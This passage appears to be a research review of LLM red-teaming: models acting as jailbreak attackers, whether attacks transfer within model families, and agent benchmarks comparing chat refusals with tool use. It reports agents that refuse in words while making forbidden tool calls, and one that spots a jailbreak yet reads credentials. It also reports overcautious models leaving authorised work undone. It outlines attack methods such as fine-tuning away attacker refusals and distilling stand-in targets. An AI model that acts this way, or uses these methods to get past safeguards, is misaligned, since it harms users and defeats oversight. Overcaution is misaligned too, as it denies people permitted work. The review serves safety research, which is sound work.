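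With 360 replies per request, even a few mistaken 5s could inflate the headline. There are two reasons to think that they didn't inflate it much. Hagendorff and colleagues report the average of the three scores, so a reply presumably needed full marks from all three judges. And Claude 4 Sonnet's 2,800 replies included top scores on only two requests, which would be unlikely if the judges were handing out 5s carelessly. (About half of Claude's replies were refusals, which are easy to score, so this is better evidence about clear cases than borderline ones.)

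The three researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores closely matched the judges'. But they could check only some of the answers for accuracy, so a reply that scored 5 may have contained instructions that wouldn't work.

The choice of scale matters at least as much as the choice of judge. When Hagendorff and colleagues rescored Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs on a more lenient scale from an earlier study, the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) identifies six ways of defining a harmful answer across 76 red-teaming studies. One study's success rate can therefore be twice another's even when the attacks are the same. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet's two requests and DeepSeek-V3's 63 is much too large for the choice of scale to explain, particularly since the same judges scored both.

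### Is there an "alignment regression"?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from these results that as models get better at reasoning, they also get better at defeating the safeguards of other models, especially older and less capable ones. They call this "alignment regression". Progress in AI could make the models already in use less safe.

The comparison between R1 and V3 supports part of this claim, since reasoning training seems to have produced a much better attacker. But the claim is about successive generations, and Hagendorff and colleagues didn't run older and newer attackers from the same developers against a fixed set of targets, which is roughly what you'd need to measure a trend. Qwen3 235B also shows that a large reasoning model can be a bad attacker.

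The targets' results are stronger evidence against the claim that safety simply erodes as attackers improve. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted attackers from roughly the same period on 68 of 70 requests. Resistance didn't depend on a target's age either. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, was about as resistant as the reasoning model o4-mini and considerably more resistant than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in how developers trained their models probably matter more here than the models' generation.

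A simple defence also worked fairly well. Hagendorff and colleagues ended every message to the target with a fixed reminder to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought or escalated toward harmful content. In a test with R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer. They didn't test how many ordinary requests the reminder would cause a model to refuse.

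The claim is most convincing for a model that never changes. If a developer releases a model's weights and people use it for years, its safeguards stay the same while the available attackers improve, whereas a developer that keeps updating its models can respond to those attackers.

In newer results, Anthropic's models don't become steadily easier or harder to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. On the two kinds of attack that all the models faced, 5.76% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1. A single persuasive message, with no feedback or second try, worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

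The newer model resisted attacks less well than its predecessor, which is a regression in the ordinary sense. The change appears to be in the target rather than the attacker, so this isn't the mechanism that Hagendorff and colleagues proposed.

### Models that refuse the role

Other researchers have since told models to act as red-teamers, and the models cooperated much less. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested this with 466 medical questions that patients might ask a chatbot. They told an attacker model that it was an expert red-teaming researcher. After the target model answered each question, the attacker wrote up to three follow-up messages to draw out harmful medical information.

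GPT-4o-mini never refused in 1,398 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacking a copy of itself, refused to write 7.9% of its first follow-ups, 32.2% of its second and 53.9% of its third. Sheoran and Hao suggest that safety training may carry over to the attacker's role. The rising rate would fit a model that detects where a conversation is heading only after contributing to it, but they didn't test this explanation.

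Their software didn't detect these refusals and sent them to the target as if they were attacks, which made the later scores useless, but the results for the first follow-up are still informative. Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsafe answer 49.4% of the time when Sonnet wrote that follow-up, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini did. Sonnet may simply be the better attacker, and because Sheoran and Hao didn't try it on any other target, they can't say whether attacking a copy of itself helped. "Unsafe" here meant a score of at least 3 out of 5 from a single judge, a much lower bar than Hagendorff and colleagues' top score.

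In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tried wouldn't act as attackers, even when the instructions described the work as red-teaming. Only the Qwen3 models cooperated consistently. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for only 16 to 21 of 100 harmful requests, depending on the target, and many of those were weak.

This is compatible with Qwen3 235B's failure in the earlier experiment, because a model's willingness to write attacks is different from its skill at writing them. The set-up may also have helped. In ATTCK-R, the attacker writes its plan and its next message in separate fields, so software can send the message without revealing the plan. It also keeps a record of tactics that worked before. With this support, even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded on an average of 76% of requests against targets with an added safety prompt.

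The Qwen3 attackers succeeded on about 60% of requests against one of those targets, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI. This is the best evidence here that a cooperative attacker can still jailbreak a recent model. The figure may be somewhat high, because the attackers had up to eight turns and three retries, and Rahman and colleagues estimate that their judge wrongly flagged about 12% of acceptable answers. Still, the result suggests that a developer gains limited protection from teaching its own model to refuse the attacker's role, because an adversary can use a more compliant model from another developer.

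An adversary can also train the refusals away. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. Ramesh and colleagues had got GPT-4 to cooperate, so the rate depends heavily on how you ask. Owiredu-Ashley instead trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on about 10,700 examples of attack-writing, which took roughly ten hours on one graphics processor. The trained model jailbroke its targets in four of 15 conversations (two with Claude Opus 4.6 and one each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), which is far too few to rank the targets.

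Even this attacker refused three times, always when the target was Gemini. Each refusal used up a turn without sending Gemini anything, which made Gemini look more resistant than the evidence supported. The same error could affect any test that uses a refusal-trained attacker, including self-attacks, where a low success rate was already hard to interpret.

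## Is a model especially good at attacking its own family?

There's no good evidence yet that a model is especially good at attacking its own family. Two accounts of why attacks succeed imply different answers, and no published study seems to have tested them against each other.

On the shared-weakness account, a developer's models have similar weaknesses because they learn from much of the same data and go through similar safety training. A prompt that jailbreaks one of them should tend to jailbreak the others, and an attacker from the same family should have an advantage over an equally capable outsider. On the capability-gap account, success depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target, so a model from the same family is no more dangerous than any other model of the same ability.

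Even if models in the same family share weak points, an attacker from that family doesn't necessarily have an advantage. In a PAIR-style loop, the attacker tries prompts on the target and revises them based on the replies, so a model from another family can find the same weak points by trial and error. A same-family attacker should have the largest advantage when it gets few tries at the real target and has to practise on a substitute, such as a copy or a closely related model.

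### The capability gap

The best evidence for the capability-gap account comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs. An earlier version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500.

Panfilov and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of attacker models refusing to cooperate by fine-tuning open models on examples of compliance with harmful requests. The target models kept their safeguards, and the study used closed models only as targets.

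To measure capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the gap between them is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. The logarithms stretch the scale near the top, where a few extra points are harder to gain. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

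success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

Here k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The fitted values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies them to illustrative exam scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap (δ) | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 70% | 50% | +0.85 | 66% |
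| 50% | 70% | −0.85 | 9% |
| 90% | 85% | +0.46 | 50% |

The first row shows a model attacking a copy of itself. Both copies have the same capability, so the gap is zero and the curve predicts 31%, whether the model is weak or strong. Swapping the attacker and target in a pair that scores 70% and 50% changes the prediction from 66% to 9%. In the last row, a lead of only five points raises the prediction from 31% to 50%, because the scale is stretched near the top of the exam. Small errors in measuring two strong models could therefore change the prediction quite a lot.

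Panfilov and colleagues report three trends. More capable models are better attackers. Success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. And success tracks the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which suggests that understanding people helps a model to manipulate a target. I'd treat that last trend cautiously

A model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, and answering exam questions about psychology isn't the same as persuading someone.

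The effect of the attacker's capability is better supported than the effect of the target's. Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each target, which holds the target fixed while the attackers vary. This is close to the comparison that Hagendorff and colleagues needed for their "alignment regression" claim, and it supports the part of that claim which says that stronger attackers threaten models that stay the same. The effect of the target's capability is harder to isolate because safety training also varies between targets. Developers of newer, more capable targets have often put more work into safety too, so that work may explain some of the protection that seems to come from capability.

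The gap clearly isn't the only factor in whether an attack succeeds. In Kritz and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually succeeded against itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually failed, although both had a gap of zero. Differences in safety training could easily explain this, but family alone can't, because each attacker was the same model as its target.

None of this rules out a family effect. Panfilov and colleagues' curve has no term for whether the attacker and target are related, and they don't discuss the question. Any advantage a model has in attacking its own family could be hidden in the scatter around the curve.

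### Do similar models share weak points?

The main evidence for shared weaknesses comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025). The study tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 10,329 prompts ten times. The prompts combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests.

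They measured how alike two models are without using any harmful prompts. Each model read 10,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers recorded its internal activity about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

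Two models score highly if they group the same instructions together. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure shouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues then checked whether a prompt's strength on one model, meaning its average harm score over ten replies, predicted which prompts would succeed on another. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. For dissimilar models it was sometimes poor and sometimes good, so similarity seems to be sufficient for shared weaknesses but not necessary. (A good prediction means that the same prompts tend to work on both models. It doesn't mean that many prompts work.)

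Similarity isn't the same as family, though. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of those, or 15 distinct pairs. Three of the pairs match one 70-billion-parameter Llama with another. These Llamas share a family and a size, and probably have fairly similar ability, so we can't tell from them which of those traits makes their weaknesses alike.

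The second experiment is more informative because it deliberately changed how similar one model was to another. Angell and colleagues used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. They did this with three pairs of models from different families, for example training a Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers. The students learned only from the teachers' answers to harmless instructions and from some of their own earlier refusals, which were included to preserve their safeguards.

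Similarity rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 for Gemma–Qwen. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and new attacks developed on the student, at every threshold for what counted as a strong jailbreak.

This is decent causal evidence for shared weaknesses, although a student trained on a third model's answers would be a useful control. It also suggests that belonging to the target's family matters less. If a Qwen model can become a better stand-in for a Gemma model by imitating its harmless answers, an attacker can train a similar enough model without starting from one in the target's family. Distilling within a family, by contrast, barely changed similarity. Angell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how closely a model of a given capacity can match another, and note that smaller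 models in a family often already come from distillation or from the same training data.

The strategies in the fixed set already existed, and an optimisation procedure produced the new attacks. Neither experiment had a model write jailbreaks for other models in its family. So the results support the claim that similar models are vulnerable to similar jailbreaks, but they don't show that a model is especially good at writing jailbreaks for its own family.

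### Attacks that carry over, and attacks that don't

Other transfer experiments suggest that a family connection is neither enough for an attack to carry over nor required.

Some of the clearest failures of jailbreaks to transfer come from models that read images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that images optimised to jailbreak one model transferred only to "highly similar" ones. Images optimised against eight highly similar models at once worked almost perfectly on most of the remaining similar models, but failed on one which, unlike the others, was trained in two stages. The researchers had no mathematical definition of "highly similar". Angell and colleagues' measure later offered roughly that for text.

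A small change to a model can also block transfer. *Snare* (2026) tested adversarial suffixes, the kind of character string that GCG searches for, on a base model and a version adapted using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Suffixes found on either version almost never worked on the other, even though the two were very closely related. The paper is about defending against such suffixes, so this result probably isn't typical of ordinary updates. Suffixes are also unusually brittle. A jailbreak in plain language, which is what a model would normally write, may survive changes that make a suffix fail.

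Some attacks also transfer well to models from other families. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 prompts that had earned the top harm score against the open model gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to closed frontier models, where they succeeded at high rates. However, these prompts were the best from a larger search, and gpt-oss-120b was also the judge, so flaws in its judgment could have affected the results.

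In the same study, prompts found on one open model could work well on another, while prompts transferred in the opposite direction did worse. Similarity alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The strength of the prompts or the robustness of the target must also matter. The researchers suggest that larger open models are better for developing attacks.

Ramesh and colleagues' results with IRIS also suggest that being from the same family doesn't help much. Prompts that GPT-4 Turbo had refined worked about as often on Claude 3 Opus, an unrelated model, as on GPT-4, which is from the same family as GPT-4 Turbo.

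### How to separate family from capability

Attack prompts can transfer well between two models of the same family for reasons unrelated to the family. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested prompts from several open models on closed ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B was among the best sources of prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable target. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was also among the best sources, so the Google pair isn't good evidence that Google's models share a weakness. The researchers' explanation is that Gemma and Llama both resist attacks fairly well, so a prompt has to be more sophisticated to succeed on them and then works better elsewhere.

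To rule out this kind of mistake, you'd need at least two families, with an attacker and a target from each, and you'd have to test all four combinations. Here is an invented example:

| | Target from family A | Target from family B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker from family A** | 73% | 50% |
| **Attacker from family B** | 50% | 27% |

These numbers show no family effect, even though the highest success rate is for family A attacking itself. A's attacker is better than B's against both targets, A's target is weaker than B's against both attackers, and these two differences explain the whole table.

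The test is whether the within-family pairs do better than the cross-family pairs once these differences cancel out. Write L(A→B) for the success rate of A's attacker against B's target, converted to the same logarithmic scale that Panfilov and colleagues used for exam scores. The family effect is then

½ × [L(A→A) + L(B→B) − L(A→B) − L(B→A)]

In the example this comes to zero. If the capability-gap account is right, it should be about zero for real models too, because each attacker's and each target's capability is added once and subtracted once. A clearly positive result would mean that models are better at attacking their own family than the capability gap predicts. The result could also be negative, for instance if developers train their models to resist attacks written by earlier members of the same family.

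A convincing test would use many families and train the refusals out of every attacker, since a target can seem robust only because the attacker is unwilling to attack it. It should also vary the number of attempts, because a same-family attacker might have an advantage on the first attempt that disappears once attackers from other families get some feedback. I found no published study of this kind, but Panfilov and colleagues may already have most of the data. Their 600 attacker-target pairs span several families, so an easy first step would be to add a term to their analysis for whether the attacker and target share a family.

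### Siblings with unequal safeguards

A developer or user can create a sibling that differs from the original mainly in its safeguards, for example by training the refusals out of an open model. In Panfilov and colleagues' design, a model attacking itself would also involve such a pair, with an unlocked copy attacking the guarded original.

An unlocked copy is useful for writing attacks because it cooperates, but it's a poor model to test them on. It answers harmful requests anyway, so an attack that succeeds on it is little evidence that the same attack would work on the guarded version. To find out which prompts work, the attacker still needs access to the guarded version or to a model with similar refusals.

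Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a different case. Anthropic's system card describes them as two configurations of one new model, and its launch announcement calls them the same underlying model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are AI systems separate from the main model. The next versions kept this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

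In principle, someone with access to Mythos 5 could have it write attacks on Fable 5. The capability gap would be about zero, and Mythos 5 would probably be good to practise on as far as the model's own refusals are concerned. But an attack on Fable 5 also has to get past the classifiers:

chance of success = chance of passing the classifiers × chance that the model then answers

Practice on Mythos 5 helps mostly with the second part, getting the underlying model to answer. Sharing weights with Fable 5 gives Mythos 5 no obvious insight into the classifiers, which are separate systems. Suppose Mythos 5 writes a prompt that the underlying model answers 60% of the time, but the classifiers let such prompts through only 5% of the time. The attack then works on 3% of attempts. The system card also mentions a safeguard that triggers a fallback to an Opus model, which would send the attacker's prompt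 to a different model from the one it was developed on.

Mythos 5 might also refuse to help. It has fewer outside safeguards, but it keeps what it learned in training. Anthropic's automated assessment found that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, which includes cooperating with misuse, was low and similar to Opus 4.8's.

There seems to be no public report of Mythos 5 writing attacks on Fable 5, successful or not. Anthropic is best placed to test this, since it could switch Fable 5's classifiers on and off and measure how much of the resistance comes from them and how much from the underlying model, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

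## Does a refusal in chat carry over when the model has tools?

A model that refuses a request in chat is less likely to carry out a similar request with tools, but it may still do so. In a 2026 test, five open models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The success rates in the self-attack and transfer experiments depend on what the target wrote, so they could leave out unsafe tool calls entirely. An adversary who wants a model to do something, not explain it, may need only a weaker jailbreak or none.

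### What the first agent tests found

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for agents in 11 categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variants with different amounts of detail and added hints bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order, with the result of one call feeding into the next. The tools are simulated, so the agent doesn't send real emails, for example.

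An agent's harm score depends on how much of the task it completes. Each task has a checklist, and ordinary code does most of the checks, such as whether the agent wrote to the right address. A model that agrees to help but does the task badly gets a low score, which is useful because some jailbreaks leave a model too confused to be much help. Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a harmless version of each task to measure how well a model does when it has no reason to refuse.

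Their jailbreak was a fixed template from earlier work on chatbots, which they adapted slightly and used once per task on every model. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, jailbroken | Jailbroken, counting only tasks it didn't refuse | Harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
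| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

Mistral Large 2 hardly needed jailbreaking, since it refused only 1.1% of the plain requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of them, but only 17% when the jailbreak template was added. On the harmful tasks that it then accepted, Sonnet scored almost the same as on the harmless versions (the two scores were 81.9% and 82.0%), so the jailbreak reduced its competence very little. Its score of 68.7% across all the jailbroken requests is a better estimate of what an adversary would get, because it includes the tasks that Sonnet still refused. The close match between the other two scores is also partly luck, because leaving out refusals changes which tasks count. On the few plain requests that Sonnet accepted, it scored 91.0%.

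The template had no effect on Llama 3.1 405B, and Claude 3 Haiku refused more often with it than without it.

Some developers let a customer force the model to call a tool. This setting weakened refusals without any jailbreak, doubling Sonnet's harm score to 26.9%. The effect resembles the one Wei and colleagues got by dictating how a reply must begin, because a model that opens its reply with a tool call has already started to comply.

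To compare agents with chatbots, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote many of the tasks so that a single written answer would do. GPT-4o refused 73% of these chat versions and 50% of the agent versions. For Sonnet, the figures were 95.5% and 88.6%. The jailbreak widened Sonnet's gap a great deal: it refused 73% of the jailbroken chat requests but only 30% of the jailbroken agent tasks. (Claude 3 Haiku was again the exception, and refused more as a jailbroken agent than as a jailbroken chatbot.)

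The gap was much larger for agents that use a web browser. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) collected 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. For example, one chat task was to write a harmful email, and the browser version was to write it on a mail site and send it. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. After the researchers reworded the requests the browser agent had refused, its total rose to 98%. On the original browser requests, agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B attempted only 11% and 10%.

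Kumar and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the agent was responsible. When they gave the models the browser requests with dummy tools but no browser, the models mostly kept refusing. When they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before the chat requests, only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. They hypothesize that developers hadn't included this kind of agent work in safety training, which would be a case of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization.

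Another possible cause is that the browser software apparently kept prompting the agent for a next action after a refusal, for up to ten steps. In their logs, some agents apologised at two steps in a row and then took the action anyway. Like repeated jailbreak attempts, repeated prompting gives an agent more opportunities to fail than a chatbot that refuses once.

Other researchers soon found similar gaps. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that web agents were more vulnerable than standalone models with the same safety training. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the standalone model refused every malicious task, while the web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of them. The survey also covers a test of coding agents, in which attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often on average when the model was put inside an agent.

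### Recent models are more cautious, sometimes too cautious

The models in those tests are now old, and recent ones do much better at avoiding harmful actions. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested 14 models, plus three agent products built on two of them, on 1,000 families of tasks. They started each family from an openly harmful agent task and generated three relatives that use the same tools and a similar workflow:

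- a task that looks routine but requires an action the agent has no permission to take
- a task that looks risky but is fully authorised
- an ordinary, clearly harmless task

The first two matter most, because an agent that reacts only to alarming words will get both wrong.

| Model | Avoided harm on unauthorised tasks that look routine | Completed authorised tasks that look risky |
|---|---|---|
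| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Grok-4.5 | 95.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.2% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |

The results in the left-hand column are impressive, and they suggest that the top three models rarely fail in the way that was common in 2024. They can't be compared directly with AgentHarm's results to measure progress, because AgentHarm used different tasks and scoring. Yang and colleagues also wrote their tasks in advance, and an attacker model that revises its request after every refusal might well succeed more often.

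The right-hand column shows the downside of this caution. GPT-5.5 failed to complete more than 70% of the risky-looking tasks that it was allowed to do. Lack of ability probably isn't the main reason. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B and an "uncensored" version of it. Completion was 37.1% for the standard version and 90.2% for the uncensored one, so the standard version could probably have done most of the work it left undone. The share of unauthorised tasks handled safely was lower in the uncensored version, at 66.4% compared with 97.4%. A safety score can also be high because a model does very little. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, avoided harm on 78.7% of the unauthorised tasks but handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly.

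The software around the model also affects its behaviour. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% inside OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using tools until it finishes. Its safety score on the unauthorised tasks barely changed. Changing the software had a much smaller effect than Kumar and colleagues found when they moved GPT-4o from chat into a browser, but it's another reason to test the whole agent.

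Automatic judges scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and counted 2 or more as a pass. Their scores came within a point of human scores in 96.7% of comparisons, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure, so small gaps between the leading models don't mean much.

### Refusing in words while making the call

Nobody had counted the apologising agents in Kumar and colleagues' logs. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model's tool calls don't match what it says. They tested six models in simulated workplaces from six regulated fields, including finance, law and IT operations. Each workplace had four or five tools and some planted personal data. Five of the seven scenarios in each field used a jailbreak, and the other two were plain requests for data the agent shouldn't touch.

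They scored every run in two ways. Fixed rules checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call, and a search for refusal phrases checked whether its final message declined the request without revealing personal data. A run counts towards the GAP score if both are true:

GAP = the final text refuses, and the model attempted at least one forbidden call

The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, strongly affected whether the model attempted forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a neutral prompt, one that told the model to check whether an action was authorised, and one that encouraged it to call tools freely. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

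| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Even with the safety reminder, models refused in words but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the jailbreak runs under that prompt. All six models did this. The mismatch was most striking in GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. Its final message was a refusal in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The equivalent figure for Claude was 7%.

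The final message comes after all the tool calls, so some of the models that refused may have looked up the data, realised they shouldn't share it, and declined. Cartagena and Teixeira think exploration is an unlikely explanation, because in 167 of the 219 cases the model made exactly one forbidden call and stopped. But you'd expect the same from a model that looked up the data and then refused. In most of the workplaces, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. Reading a file without permission is a failure, but a less serious one than sending it to somebody.

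This strict definition also helps to explain why GPT-5.2 looks so much worse here than GPT-5.5 does in AgentBoundary. The two tests used different tasks and different definitions of harm, so the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is probably smaller than the gap between their results.

Claude's lead mostly came from using no tools at all, which it did in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude was avoiding tools and wasn't better at following policy. That seems a little harsh, because making no tool call is often the right response to a request for data the user shouldn't have, and leaving those runs out removes the clearest refusals. DeepSeek is a better example of mere avoidance. Encouraging it to use tools made it use fewer, for unexplained reasons, and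 its safety score rose from 21% to 50%. Most of that improvement disappeared when Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with a tool call.

Some failures resemble the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found in reasoning models. In one run, Claude correctly identified a role-play jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It then decided that using the tools was legitimate anyway, because their access controls would stop anything improper, and tried to read four production credentials. The controls did stop it in this run. A rough keyword search classed 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where it noticed the risk and went ahead. GPT-5.2 sometimes redacted personal data in its message while passing the real values to a tool.

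### The same request with and without tools

In *Mind the GAP* the models always had tools, so it can't tell us whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made that comparison with 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes as a matched triple:

1. A chat version makes no mention of tools, and the model has none.
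2. A normal tool version asks for the same thing and names the tools, which the model can now call.
3. A stress version adds pressure of the kind found in jailbreaks.

Each field has five tools, such as one that places trades and one that retrieves patient records. Each of the 20 tools has one forbidden-action check, a short piece of code that reads the tool's name and the details the model filled in. A check might flag a call that requests protected health data, leaves a required approval blank, or sends something to an outsider. The checks score the calls without a judge model, and they raised false alarms on only 1.4–3.4% of the harmless runs with tools. A separate model, Claude Opus 5, classified each chat reply as a refusal or not.

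The main measure is conditioned divergence, which ignores every request that the model didn't refuse in chat:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 requests in chat, or about 289. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%. It is sensible to count only refused requests, because otherwise a model that refuses nothing could look consistent by being unsafe both in chat and with tools.

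It doesn't report how often the model made an unsafe call on requests it hadn't refused, which would be a useful comparison, but we can work this out from the other figures. Qwen made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 calls on requests it had refused leaves 59 unsafe calls on the 95 requests it hadn't refused, or 62%. The last column of the table gives this rate for each model.

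| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests it had refused | Unsafe call on requests it hadn't refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

A refusal in chat is some guide to what a model will do with tools. Llama and Gemma were each about half as likely to make an unsafe call if they had refused the request in chat. For Qwen, the difference was small enough to be chance. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high, so their chat refusal rates didn't show which would be the safer agent.

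Command R7B's low figure is only partly reassuring, because it may mainly reflect a general tendency to use tools less. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called one on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Jailbreak-style pressure made surprisingly little difference. It raised divergence to 65.7% for Qwen and 34.7% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Most of the divergence already appeared with ordinary requests.

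Safety reminders in the system prompt helped, as they had in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. Compared with a neutral prompt, a reminder cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Mistral hardly improved, from 25% to 23%. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so an operator might as well use one, but relying on it with a model like Qwen3-14B would be a mistake.

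### What these comparisons can't separate

The five models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and several date from 2024, so their results don't show that a current frontier model would have a divergence near 52%. AgentBoundary's results suggest that some frontier models would do far better, although Yang and colleagues didn't test chat versions of their tasks.

Another problem is that the design changes the model's access to tools and the wording of the request at the same time. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name particular ones to use. A prompt that names a tool and includes instructions for using it is more specific, sounds more like routine office work, and might get more compliance even from a model with no tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to tool access specifically, but elsewhere they call the failure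 intrinsic to the tool-call setting, which goes further than their evidence.

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of tools, you'd test each model on both wordings, with and without tools. Earlier tests cover parts of this comparison. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote half of their prompts without naming any tool, and this made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, where naming the tool lowered the safe rate by 10 percentage points. That suggests naming tools isn't the main cause, at least for larger models. But Kumar and colleagues gave their models both tool-style wording and dummy tools, and the models mostly kept refusing. Their requests were more blatantly harmful than most of Cartagena and Teixeira's, which were often harmful only because an approval was missing or a record was protected. A model may need to recognise that kind of harm from the details of an action, which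 is probably harder than recognising a request for a threatening email.

A lack of tools does not explain why the models refused harmful requests in chat. They had no tools for the *harmless* chat requests either, and they refused almost none of those. If the models had been declining because they couldn't look up a record, and a judge had mistaken that for a safety refusal, the harmless requests would have shown more refusals too.

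### Does a weaker refusal signal explain it?

Gupta and colleagues looked inside their five models for a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues had found, to see whether tools weaken it. They recorded each model's activity at the moment before it replied, averaged this over the harmful chat requests and over the harmless ones, and took the difference:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

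A new prompt's refusal activation is how far it pushes the model along this direction. When the models had tools, the average refusal activation on harmful requests fell in four of the five models, all except Llama.

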